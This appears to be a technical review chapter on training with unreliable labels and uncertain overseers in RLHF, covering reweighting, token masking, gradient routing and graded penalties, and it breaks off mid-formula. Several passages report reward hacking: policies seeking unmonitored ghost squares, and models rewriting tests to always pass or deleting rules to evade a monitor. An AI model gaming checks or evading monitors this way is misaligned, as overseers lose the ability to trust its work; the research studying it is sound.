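Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair of answers a reliability weight. At a weight of 1 the label is used as given, at 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0 it is reversed. Their method, RW-DPO, starts every pair at 1 and lowers the weight only where the policy's preference strongly contradicts the label. They reversed some labels at random in a set of 19,852 comparisons, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on it, and compared its answers with those of a model trained on the original labels with ordinary DPO. A win rate of 50% in this comparison means the two models' answers were equally good.

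| Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO did worse than making no correction at all, even though it was given the true share of reversed labels. The two newer methods, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, held steady, but probably not because they identified the wrong labels. Luo and colleagues found that reversed pairs received no more than their proportional share of PLC-DPO's corrections. RW-DPO targeted reversed pairs more accurately but still gave no better answers on average. It lowered the weight of about 30% of the reversed pairs and 11–13% of the correctly labelled ones, so at most half of the pairs it down-weighted were actually reversed. Both methods also slightly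 beat ordinary DPO when the researchers reversed no labels, so some of the benefit may come from restraining the policy in general or from correcting errors already in the data.

There is also a limit on what any such method can learn from one vote per pair. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be right or reversed, even someone who knows the true margin *d* will misclassify it with a probability of at least:

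1 / (1 + e^|*d*|)

The chance of a vote against the favored option is about 2% in a clear case, with a margin of 4, but 38% in a close one, with a margin of 0.5. In a close case, such a vote could be a mistake or an honest minority opinion, and only more votes can show which.

Systematic errors are harder to handle than random ones. In simulations, RW-DPO's estimation error was 0.53 when label reversals depended on a feature unrelated to quality and 0.38 when they were random. If the policy has already learned a bias from its labels, the method will tend to down-weight the labels that contradict that bias.

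### Where hard labels did better

Results from process reward models favour hard labels over soft ones. These overseers score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. To label a step automatically, developers can have a model finish the solution several times from that point. The soft label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if any attempt does and 0 otherwise.

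In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared hard and soft labels using eight attempts per step. Early models trained with either kind scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. With 3 million training examples, there was still no significant difference.

The researchers then had a language-model judge look for errors, and kept only the 1.5 million examples where the first error it found matched the one located using the eight attempts. Models trained on either kind of label improved, but those trained on hard labels were now substantially better on ProcessBench and at picking the best of eight answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that noise had hidden the difference before.

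They offer two reasons. First, a step is either correct or not, but the soft label measures how likely a particular model is to solve the problem from that step. If a correct step in a hard problem leads to the right answer in three of eight attempts, its soft label is 0.375, which trains the overseer to give that step a low score. Second, eight attempts give only a rough estimate of that likelihood. If the true success rate is 50%, the measured share has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

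Another of their tests fits the first reason. They tried hard labels that counted a step as correct only if the share of successful attempts exceeded a threshold of one-eighth, two-eighths and so on. Results got worse as the threshold rose, so it was better to count a step as correct even when only one attempt in eight succeeded.

The paper's basic set-up uses cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones, which weakens the comparison, but the objection to the soft labels still holds. If 60% of raters prefer a joke, a label of 0.6 describes disagreement that the overseer should learn, whereas the same label for a problem that 60% of attempts solve mostly describes the model that made the attempts.

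Other developers still choose soft labels here. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) argues that estimates near 0.5 produce weaker gradients, so uncertain steps have less influence. This is true only if the overseer is already unsure. If the overseer scores a step 0.95 and the label is 0.5, the label lowers the score with a gradient of magnitude 0.45.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) combine soft labels and down-weighting in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. They start with hard labels and use a language model to discount attempts that succeeded only by correcting the step in question. This raised the average ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. They then train the overseer, replace a label with the overseer's score wherever the two differ by more than a set amount, and train again. Most labels stay hard because only the disputed ones are replaced. After several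 rounds, the ProcessBench average reached 57.4. The method relies on most of the remaining labels being correct, since otherwise the overseer would replace good labels with its own mistakes.

### Weighting the policy's update

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a method called UARM that builds the overseer's uncertainty into GRPO's advantages. (Other methods subtract the uncertainty from the reward, which makes them hedged penalties.)

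UARM's reward model predicts several quantiles of the rating an answer might receive, such as the value that the rating has a 10% chance of falling below. The median serves as the reward. The researchers then use held-out ratings to choose how many neighbouring quantiles an interval must span to contain the true rating 90% of the time. A new rollout gets the narrowest interval of that kind, and its width becomes an estimate of noise:

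noise = (interval width / 1.645)²

The weight compares this noise with the real differences in quality within the group:

signal = group variance − average noise

weight = signal / (signal + noise)

advantage = weight × (reward − group mean) / √signal

If the average noise exceeds the group variance, the method sets the signal to a tiny positive number. A rollout with very little noise gets a weight close to 1, and one whose noise is nine times the signal gets 0.1.

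The noise formula appears to contain an error. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the mean, so its full width is 3.29 standard deviations. Dividing the full width by 1.645 gives twice the correct standard deviation and four times the correct noise variance.

Pan and colleagues motivate the method with a group of four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a concise, useful answer a score of 8 and mistakenly gives 20 to a long answer full of bold text and buzzwords. The group mean is 9, so GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one +1.66.

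Suppose the noise variance is 144 for the wordy answer and 1 for each of the others. The average noise variance is 36.75. Subtracting this from the group variance of about 43.9 leaves a signal variance of about 7.2. The wordy answer gets a weight of 0.05 and the others get 0.88.

| Answer | Score | GRPO | UARM | UARM with a weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 8 | −0.15 | −0.33 | +0.79 |
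| Wordy | 20 | +1.66 | +0.19 | +0.26 |
| Other two, on average | 4 | −0.75 | −1.64 | −0.52 |

UARM removes most of the undeserved reward for the wordy answer, but it also lowers the useful answer's advantage. UARM leaves the group mean unweighted at 9, so the unreliable score of 20 still raises the baseline for the other answers. The smaller divisor then magnifies the useful answer's shortfall. The last column applies the same weights to the mean, which lowers it to 5.6 and makes the useful answer's advantage positive. This is only a calculation, and a weighted mean might cause other problems in training.

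One very uncertain rollout can also nearly eliminate the advantages of a whole group. If the noise variance of the wordy answer were 180, the average noise variance would exceed the group variance. The signal and all four advantages would then be close to zero, even though the other three answers have reliable scores. The fourfold error makes this more likely.

The paper's abstract says that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment compared with standard GRPO. However, its experiments test only how well the reward model predicts ratings in fixed datasets, and its closing section leaves broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work. For each method, the researchers calculated R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, on the half of the test examples with the least estimated uncertainty.

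| Dataset | No uncertainty estimate (random half) | Best earlier method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

This is good evidence for using the intervals to abstain at 50% coverage, although the lead over earlier methods is small. It doesn't show that the weights improve a policy. The test examples also came from the same datasets as the training examples, unlike a policy's changing outputs. Quantiles describe how much ratings varied for similar answers in the training data, which is mostly aleatoric uncertainty. The training loss doesn't force the interval to widen for an unfamiliar answer, so the wordy answer could receive a narrow interval and keep most of its weight.

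### What down-weighting loses

Down-weighting an uncertain case assumes that the policy can learn less from it. This is reasonable when the label is close to a coin toss, but uncertain cases can also be the most useful ones. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* notes that modest confidence often means that both answers are good. A policy can learn finer distinctions from such pairs than from pairs with one obviously terrible answer, although the paper's own method reduces the influence of modest-confidence pairs.

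The loss is largest when success is rare. Suppose one of 16 rollouts solves a hard problem with an unusual method, and the other 15 fail. GRPO gives the success an advantage of about +3.9. If the success gets a weight of 0.1 because the overseer has rarely seen that method, the advantage falls to 0.39, and the policy learns a tenth as much from its only good example.

Rare failures have the same problem. In the invented example, 40 of the 100 bad outputs are in the middle band and 45 are in the high band. If a developer gives the middle band very little weight and training eliminates the bad outputs in the high band, 40 of the remaining 55 are in the middle band. The share of bad outputs that the pipeline barely trains on rises from 40% to 73%.

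Cho and colleagues make a related complaint about filtering, the extreme case of down-weighting, in which doubtful examples get zero weight. They object that it discards pairs that would be useful with a corrected label. But Zhang and colleagues got better overseers after discarding half of their data. The results are compatible if the labels Zhang and colleagues discarded were mostly wrong. A case can be uncertain because its label is unreliable or because it is difficult, and a weight based only on uncertainty treats both alike. Before reducing the weight of a whole band of cases, a developer can send a sample to a stronger judge. If the overseer's verdicts are mostly right, down-weighting the band would discard good training signal.

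## Partial updates: limiting what is learned from an unclear case

A partial update limits what an unclear case can change in the policy, whereas down-weighting shrinks the case's influence on the whole policy. A developer can exclude an unclear rollout from the update, block learning from some of its tokens, or confine its effect to some of the policy's parameters.

### "No penalty" is not "no update"

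Suppose four rollouts in a GRPO group earn rewards of 3, 3, 0 and 0, and one of the 3s may have come from a trick. The table shows the advantages under four treatments of the doubtful rollout.

| Treatment | Doubtful success | Clear success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass it | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Set its advantage to zero after normalization | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Remove it before normalization | none | +1.41 | −0.71 |
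| Subtract 3 from its reward | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Passing the rollout avoids a penalty but reinforces the possible trick as much as the clear success. Subtracting 3 discourages the rollout as much as a failure, which is a mistake if it involved no trick.

The two middle rows both stop the policy from learning directly from the doubtful rollout, but they treat the baseline differently. If the developer sets the advantage to zero after normalization, the doubtful score of 3 still raises the group mean to 1.5. The other three advantages then add up to −1 instead of 0, so training pushes the failures down more than it pushes the clear success up. Some of the probability that the failures lose goes to the doubtful answer. If the policy chooses among only these four answers with equal probability, the doubtful answer gets a quarter of the boost that a pass would give it.

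Removing the rollout before normalization lowers the mean to 1, and the remaining advantages add up to zero. In the same simple policy, a small training step then leaves the doubtful answer's probability unchanged. But in real policies, different answers depend on the same parameters, so a doubtful answer that resembles the clear success would still become more likely.

Removal also reduces the amount of training data. If the rewards were 3, 0, 0 and 0, and the 3 was doubtful, removing it would leave three identical rewards and the model would learn nothing from the group. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in groups where every answer is right, in *DAPO*, an open-source recipe for training reasoning models. As these groups become more common, fewer prompts contribute to each batch and the updates get noisier. They therefore keep sampling until the batch is full of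 prompts with mixed results. When they added this step to their recipe, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 42% to 50%.

A developer could replace doubtful rollouts in the same way, but the replacements would come mostly from prompts on which the overseer is confident. The batch would stay full while the policy trained less on prompts where the overseer is unsure.

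### Answers cut off at the length limit

Truncated answers are a common kind of unclear case. Developers cap the length of rollouts to save computation, and a rollout that reaches the cap usually stops before giving a final answer. A checker then scores it as wrong, whether the reasoning was sound and nearly finished or the policy was repeating itself.

In *PAEC* (2026), a cap of 3,072 tokens truncated about a tenth of the answers at the start of training. The share fell as the policy adapted to the limit, which is consistent with the concern raised in the paper that the cap acts as hidden pressure against long answers.

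Yu and colleagues tested an alternative called overlong filtering, which masks the loss on truncated answers so that the policy isn't trained on them. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems with integer answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Plain GRPO reached 30% on the AIME. Adding overlong filtering raised this to 36% and made training more stable. The researchers added filtering first and their other techniques one at a time after it, so the results don't show how much filtering would contribute to the final recipe, which also includes a penalty that grows as answers approach the length limit.

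In later results, the benefit of filtering depends on the length limit. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common reinforcement-learning techniques, tested filtering on Qwen3-8B and its base version. Filtering helped substantially with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but much less with a limit of 20,000. When the researchers examined the truncated answers, they found that many at 8,000 tokens were long but reasonable attempts, while most at 20,000 were repetitive text that would never have reached an answer. A truncated answer was therefore much less ambiguous at the higher limit, and usually deserved a penalty.

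*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a similar result. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages, raising the token cap from 8,000 to 32,000. Filtering helped at caps of 8,000 and 16,000 but not at 32,000.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared both versions of "no update" with ordinary training. The first version left truncated answers out of the group calculation, and the second included them but set their advantages to zero. If one of the two failures in the four-rollout example were a truncated answer, the first version would give the successes +0.71 each and the finished failure −1.41. The second would give +1, +1 and −1. Neither version beat ordinary training on the AIME when the models had a larger length budget at test time, so the team used neither in its final recipe.

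A policy has to learn to finish within its token limit, but filtering removes the penalty for running over. This drawback may partly explain these results. In *Part I*, policies trained with filtering at the 20,000-token cap wrote longer answers than those trained without it. But a smaller share of their truncated answers were endless repetition, so the missing penalty didn't simply encourage rambling.

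### Blocking the update on some tokens

Basic GRPO applies one advantage to a whole rollout. A developer who doubts only part of an answer therefore needs a token mask, which multiplies the loss by 1 on some tokens and by 0 on others.

Developers already use such masks for agents. When an agent calls a search engine, its rollout contains both text the policy wrote and text the search engine returned. *What Broke & Why* advises masking the returned text, because otherwise the policy learns to predict search results as if they were its own choices. It also recommends automatic checks that stop training if the mask has the wrong length or blocks every token.

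A developer could mask a doubtful passage in the same way. If a judge can't verify a claim that takes up 40 tokens of a 400-token answer, masking those 40 lets the policy keep learning from the other 360. But this only works if the reward for the rest doesn't depend on the claim. If the judge gives the whole answer a score of 0.4 because of that claim, the low score still affects the update on the other 360 tokens, but not on the claim that caused it.

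*MCPDisCo* (2026) trains agents that reason and then call external tools, with separate sets of rewards for the reasoning and the actions. Two non-overlapping masks apply each set only to its own tokens, so a mistaken judgment about the reasoning doesn't directly change how likely a tool call is. But both kinds of token still depend on the same parameters.

Masking can also limit the damage from a reward that is doubtful for every example. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trains models without true labels, so it can't reliably check the final answer. It masks the answer and trains only on the reasoning before it, so training doesn't directly make a particular answer more likely. The reward for the whole rollout still sets the advantage of the reasoning tokens, so an error in that reward can reinforce bad reasoning.

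The choice of which tokens to mask matters a great deal. *GRIT* (2026) trains models to reason about images containing text, and masks tokens that appear poorly grounded in the image. It compared this mask with a random one and an inverted one, which blocked the tokens the method would normally keep.

| Mask | OCR-Reasoning score | GRIT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 64.7 |
| *GRIT*'s choice | 24.0 | 74.9 |
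| Random | 19.5 | 62.4 |
| Inverted | 17.5 | 59.0 |

The random mask scored slightly lower than no mask, so the gain came from picking the right tokens. Likewise, a mask based on an overseer's uncertainty would help only if that uncertainty identified the tokens with unreliable rewards. None of these four methods tests this, because they choose tokens by their source, their role in the output or their connection to an image.

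### Confining an update to removable parameters

A developer can also confine what the policy learns from an unclear case to a part of the network that can be deleted later. Training computes a gradient for each example, which gives the direction and size of the change to every parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that multiplies this gradient by a mask that depends on the example. Where the mask is 0, the example can't change the network. The whole network still helps to produce the output, so the mask affects only where learning takes place. After training, the developer deletes the chosen part of the network, along with whatever was learned there.

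The researchers tested this on a small model that wrote children's stories. They tried to remove its ability to write stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. When every such story was labelled, the benchmark was a model trained from scratch on only the other stories. When only some were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering out the labelled stories did. But it also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew as the researchers routed more data.

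Routing can affect unlabelled stories through what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on the labelled stories builds features in the removable region, and those features also help the network predict similar stories that nobody labelled. This reduces the error on the unlabelled stories, so the rest of the network learns less from them.

Cloud and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement-learning experiment in which a policy had to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a 5×5 grid. The reward function distinguished the two only at monitored squares, and the policy's observations showed which squares were monitored. When the researchers penalized monitored visits to the ghost, the policy learned to avoid monitored ghosts and seek out unmonitored ones. With gradient routing, they trained one module to reach the diamond and another to reach the ghost, then used only the diamond module.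 With 5% of squares monitored, this worked about as well as other methods with six times as much monitoring.

### How confinement holds up under label errors

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, introduces a version called selective gradient masking, which has an explicit category for unclear data.

| Classifier's view of the example | Parameters used | Parameters updated |
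|---|---|---|
| Confidently unwanted | All | Removable only |
| Uncertain | All | All |
| Confidently wanted | Permanent only | Permanent only |

The uncertain examples get ordinary training, with no mask. The method relies on absorption to draw what the network learns from the unwanted ones towards the removable parameters. The examples confidently classed as wanted are used to make sure the network still works once those parameters are gone.

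To measure how well absorption worked, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its Spanish ability. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which means less than 1% of the information had leaked into the permanent parameters. Filtering the data with the same classifier would have left all 144 million tokens in the training set, with their full effect. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, though the largest was still tiny by current standards.

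The researchers also varied both error rates of the simulated classifier. Unless the classifier caught all of the Spanish text, masking removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did, and its advantage was largest at true positive rates between 40% and 80%. Filtering preserved English better across most of the range. These conditions favoured masking, because a tenth of the English text always had correct labels and the errors elsewhere were random.

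A test on Wikipedia used a real classifier that chose one topic for each article, so articles on medicine or chemistry can contain biology without being labeled as biology. The researchers tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters. They measured each loss of knowledge as the share of training computation that an ordinary model could skip and still match it.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
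|---|---|---|---|
| Filter biology only | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter biology and related sciences | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept much more of the related sciences than the broad one. The negative figures arise because filtering freed up training time for other articles. The removal also appears to have been fairly deep, since relearning biology took 350 steps of further training, the same as after the broad filter, but only 50 after a standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

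*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, gives each sensitive subject, such as virology, its own removable module. In tests with an 800-million-parameter model, GRAM performed as well as filtering when all the sensitive data was labelled, and removed the knowledge far better than filtering when only some was labelled. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, described the results as preliminary and had not then used GRAM in any production model.

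### Routing rollouts that a monitor flags

In reinforcement learning, the policy can respond to the overseer's mistakes. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this setting called GRAFT, which adds two small sets of parameters, or adapters, to a frozen model. One of the adapters is removable. A monitor flags rollouts without changing any rewards. Flagged rollouts update only the removable adapter, at double strength, and all other rollouts update both.

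GRAFT leaves flagged rollouts out of the group mean but keeps them in the standard deviation. If the monitor flags the doubtful success in the four-rollout example, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The permanent adapter is updated with an advantage of +1.33 for the clear success and −0.67 for each failure, and it learns nothing from the doubtful rollout. The removable adapter receives the same updates, plus double the update from the doubtful rollout, whose advantage is also +1.33. The policy therefore learns the possible trick only in the removable adapter, which the developer can delete.

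Adam, the usual optimizer, would largely cancel the doubling because it divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size. Ward and colleagues therefore calculate the estimate as if they had not routed anything.

The researchers tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with an arithmetic game in which the model had to write both a solution and the test that checked it. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing a rule from the test, or by solving an easier problem. The monitor caught only the first trick. When the researchers penalized flagged rollouts, the model gave up that trick but removed the rule in about 26% of rollouts, and changing the size of the penalty did not alter the overall pattern. With GRAFT, the full model, including its removable adapter, used the detectable trick in up to 38% of rollouts. Once the researchers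 deleted the adapter, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's.

The missing penalty may explain much of this result. A policy that already earns full reward from a detectable trick gains nothing by finding an undetectable one, and the undetectable tricks never emerged during training. The missing penalty can't explain everything, because in some simpler environments the policy used undetectable tricks throughout and GRAFT still suppressed them. Absorption is another possibility, but Ward and colleagues call their evidence for it weak.

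They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating, with labels on only a fifth of the cheating sessions. When prompted to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without the prompt, GRAFT showed no clear advantage. They trained only one model per method and tested it on 99 tasks.

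GRAFT can fail if the policy starts to cheat in every rollout, because it then has no honest solutions to learn from. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters, so deleting the removable one can also remove useful skills. To limit this, Ward and colleagues regularly trained the model with that adapter switched off. Skipping this step made no significant difference in the arithmetic game, but in two of six simpler environments it reduced performance on the intended task almost to zero. The researchers chose environments in which penalties were known to backfire, and didn't measure how often that happens in practice.

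For a middle band, the developer can either route the unclear cases or leave them unmasked, as Shilov and colleagues do. In the invented example, routing only the high band leaves 55 bad outputs among the 950 that update everything. Routing the middle band as well leaves 15 among 850, but it confines 65 good outputs to the removable part instead of 5. Routing a good output wastes a useful example, whereas penalizing it would train the policy to avoid good outputs. If absorption is strong, leaving the middle band unmasked does little harm and keeps its 60 good examples. Absorption is least certain for errors like those of a language-model judge, because Shilov and colleagues simulated random errors and Ward and colleagues used simple monitors with deliberately chosen blind spots.

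## Hedged penalties: scaling the penalty to the evidence

A hedged penalty lets an unclear case train the whole policy, unlike a partial update, but the amount of reward deducted depends on the strength of the evidence. In the simplest version, the penalty equals the overseer's score. Other versions lower the reward when several overseers disagree, or when an output is unlike anything in the overseer's training data.

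### When a score can replace the true label

Suppose a developer wants to subtract 1 from the reward of every bad output and nothing from good ones. Let *b* be 1 if an output is bad and 0 if it is good. The penalty then adds this term to the policy gradient, the average direction in which training moves the policy's parameters:

−E[*b* × ∇log π(*y*)]

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the policy produces output *y*, ∇log π(*y*) is the direction that makes *y* more likely, and E is the average over the policy's outputs. If informed people could label the same output either way, only the chance of a "bad" label affects this average:

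−E[P(bad | *y*) × ∇log π(*y*)]

A score equal to P(bad | *y*) therefore gives the same expected gradient as the true labels, with less noise. When P(bad | *y*) is 0.4, the penalty is always 0.4, whereas the true labels give a penalty of 1 for 40% of cases and 0 for the rest. Subtracting the group mean keeps the expected gradients equal.

Calibration is a weaker property because it concerns only the average over all outputs with a given score. Suppose ten outputs have a score of 0.4, and four are bad and in verse while six are good and in prose. With true labels, the policy would learn to avoid verse. With the proportional penalty, all ten outputs lose 0.4 and the policy learns nothing about verse, even though the overseer is perfectly calibrated. The equality holds for aleatoric uncertainty, where people would split over each output, but generally not for epistemic uncertainty, where a better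 judge could separate the good outputs from the bad. It can also fail once the policy's outputs differ from those the developer used to check calibration.

### Full, zero and proportional penalties in the middle band

The middle band of the invented example has 40 bad outputs, which should each lose 1, and 60 good ones, which should lose nothing. The table shows how far three possible penalties are from those targets in total.

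| Penalty on every output in the band | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 48 | 24 |

Absolute error is lowest when the whole band passes. A graded penalty can never minimise absolute error here, because the hard verdict that is right more often always does. Squared error is more relevant to training, since it reflects both noise in the gradient and errors in the average penalty. A penalty of 0.4 removes 40 points of reward from the band in total, the same as the true labels would, whereas a full penalty removes 100.

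Now suppose each output's penalty equals the share of bad outputs in its band (0.018, 0.4 or 0.9). The penalty averages 0.57 for bad outputs and 0.05 for good ones, a signal gap of 0.52.

| Treatment | J | J/σ |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the high band | 0.44 | 2.04 |
| Flag the middle and high bands | 0.78 | 2.18 |
| Proportional penalty | 0.52 | 2.40 |

If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the proportional penalty gives a much weaker signal than flagging both bands. The developer can make up the difference by multiplying all the penalties by 1.5, which raises J to 0.78. Good outputs then lose 0.07 on average, the same as when the overseer flags both bands.

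If the algorithm also divides by σ, the proportional penalty gives the strongest signal of any set of penalties for these bands. This is because J/σ increases with the correlation between the penalty and the true label, and that correlation is highest when the penalty is proportional to the share of bad outputs in each band.

A score may still be able to replace true labels, even though true labels would give a J of 1. J treats good and bad outputs as different things that the policy could choose between. If the middle band contains only toss-ups, some of the higher J comes from how the labels happened to fall, and the policy couldn't have learned from it. The drop to 0.52 is a real loss of signal if the band contains plainly good and plainly bad outputs.

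### How normalization cancels a mild penalty

The figure of 2.40 assumes a large group with outputs from every band. In a small group, dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of a milder penalty. As in the earlier group of 16, a lone penalized rollout gets the same advantage however mild its penalty. With rewards of 0, 0, 0 and −*c*, the advantages are +0.58 for the first three rollouts and −1.73 for the last at any *c* above zero.

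| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, −0.4 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0, 0, −0.4, −0.9 | +0.88, +0.88, −0.20, −1.55 |
| 1, 0.6, 0, 0 | +1.41, +0.47, −0.94, −0.94 |

The rollout with a penalty of 0.4 in the first group gets a worse advantage than the one with a penalty of 0.9 in the second. In the third group, two rollouts solved the task, and one of them received a penalty of 0.4. The task reward already separates the rollouts in this group, so the penalty has only a mild effect and the doubtful success keeps a positive advantage. A full penalty would have lowered its advantage to −0.58.

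A developer can avoid the problem by leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO and RLOO do. A developer can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does, so that one mild penalty has little effect on the divisor.

### Probabilities and verdicts as rewards

Su and colleagues also compared graded and yes-or-no rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 college-level exam questions from dozens of subjects, each with a reference answer. A judge model compared the last line of the policy's answer with the reference and output 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. The reward was either that verdict or the judge's probability of outputting 1. They used two judges, a 72-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the larger one's verdicts. The table shows the policy's accuracy on 6,000 held-out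 questions.

| Training algorithm | Judge | Verdict as reward | Probability as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 72B | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| REINFORCE | 7B | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| RLOO | 72B | 28.4% | 30.6% |
| RLOO | 7B | 28.1% | 30.0% |

Rewarding with probabilities did better than rewarding with verdicts in four of the six comparisons, but the largest gains came with one algorithm, and in one case verdicts did better by 1.5 points. Sampling error on 6,000 questions is about 0.6 points for each figure, before counting differences between training runs. On school mathematics, the two kinds of reward gave results within 0.8 points of each other every time. The researchers suspect that the judge's probabilities were close to 0 or 1 for most mathematics answers, which would make them almost the same as its verdicts.

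They also tried a graded reward without a judge, based on how many words the answer shared with the reference. It did worse than a strict matching rule in every comparison. With RLOO, for example, accuracy on the exam questions was 16.6% with the graded reward and 26.3% with the strict rule. A correct answer with extra words can earn less than a wrong answer worded like the reference, because a smaller fraction of its words match. The argument for proportional penalties applies only to probabilities, and a score between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily a probability.

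### How likely and how bad

A score of 0.4 might mean a 40% chance of a serious violation, or it might mean a violation that is certain but mild. If a serious violation has a harm of 1 and a mild one 0.4, the expected harm is 0.4 in both cases and the same penalty is reasonable. But a second judge could help only in the first case, by settling whether a serious violation occurred. If a pipeline stores only the product of likelihood and severity, it lacks the information needed to decide which case to defer.

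Some graded penalties involve no uncertainty. *DAPO* penalizes long answers by their exact token count. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises linearly to 1 at the 20,480-token limit and stays there, so the policy loses reward gradually as it nears the limit instead of all at once when it reaches it. A correct answer normally earns 1, so at 18,432 tokens it earns 0.5. Just below the limit it still earns slightly more than 0, while a short wrong answer earns −1. Adding this penalty to a recipe that already had overlong filtering raised accuracy on the AIME from 38% to 41%.

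OpenAI used a more ambiguous scale to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward with two parts, each between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The table applies it to three invented replies to a request that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
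| Detailed answer, borderline under the policy | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| General answer with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

With a yes-or-no safety verdict, the detailed answer would earn either 0.9, the highest score of the three, or 0, the lowest. The graded score ranks it second, behind the general answer, which is the policy's best choice.

The safety score is 0 for "severe or definitive" violations and an intermediate value for "borderline, low-severity" ones. A definite but trivial violation fits part of both descriptions, and so does a possible but catastrophic one. Scoring likelihood and severity separately would remove the ambiguity, and the developer could still multiply the two scores to get a reward.

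Yuan and colleagues compared this training with refusal training on two otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model trained this way gave safer answers to prompts with a possible harmful use and did about as well on clearly harmless or malicious ones. It was also more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. But the researchers also changed the example answers used before reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graded score.

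Partial credit is also graded, but it can reward answers that fail the task. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) splits each instruction into a checklist and rewards an answer by the share of items a judge marks as satisfied. Each verdict is yes or no, so the reward reflects how much of the task was done, not how sure the judge was. Averaging several verdicts reduces noise if their errors are mostly independent. However, if each verdict is 90% accurate, an answer that meets four of five requirements receives a reward of about 0.74 on average, even though it fails the task as a whole.

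Ideally, the gradient would give credit only for complete success. Dash and colleagues derive conditions that guarantee the checklist's gradient is at least as close to this ideal as the gradient from a single overall verdict. For the answer above, the guarantee applies only if the overall verdict would wrongly pass such answers at least 60% of the time. For an answer that meets just one of the five requirements, the threshold is 12%. Partial credit is therefore hardest to justify for near misses. In practice, checklist rewards still raised scores by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions that a program can check.

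### Lowering the reward when overseers disagree

A proportional penalty depends on the score itself, while a pessimistic reward also depends on how uncertain the score is. Developers usually measure this uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of reward models that they train separately and run on the same output. If ten models all give an answer 0.6, the policy gets 0.6, but if their scores average 0.6 and vary widely, it gets less.

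Hahami and colleagues derive the size of the reduction by imagining an opponent who makes the low scores in the ensemble count for more. The opponent pays a cost for moving away from equal weights, and a parameter β sets the price. With *K* models and scores *r*₁ to *r*_K, the reward that survives the opponent's best choice is:

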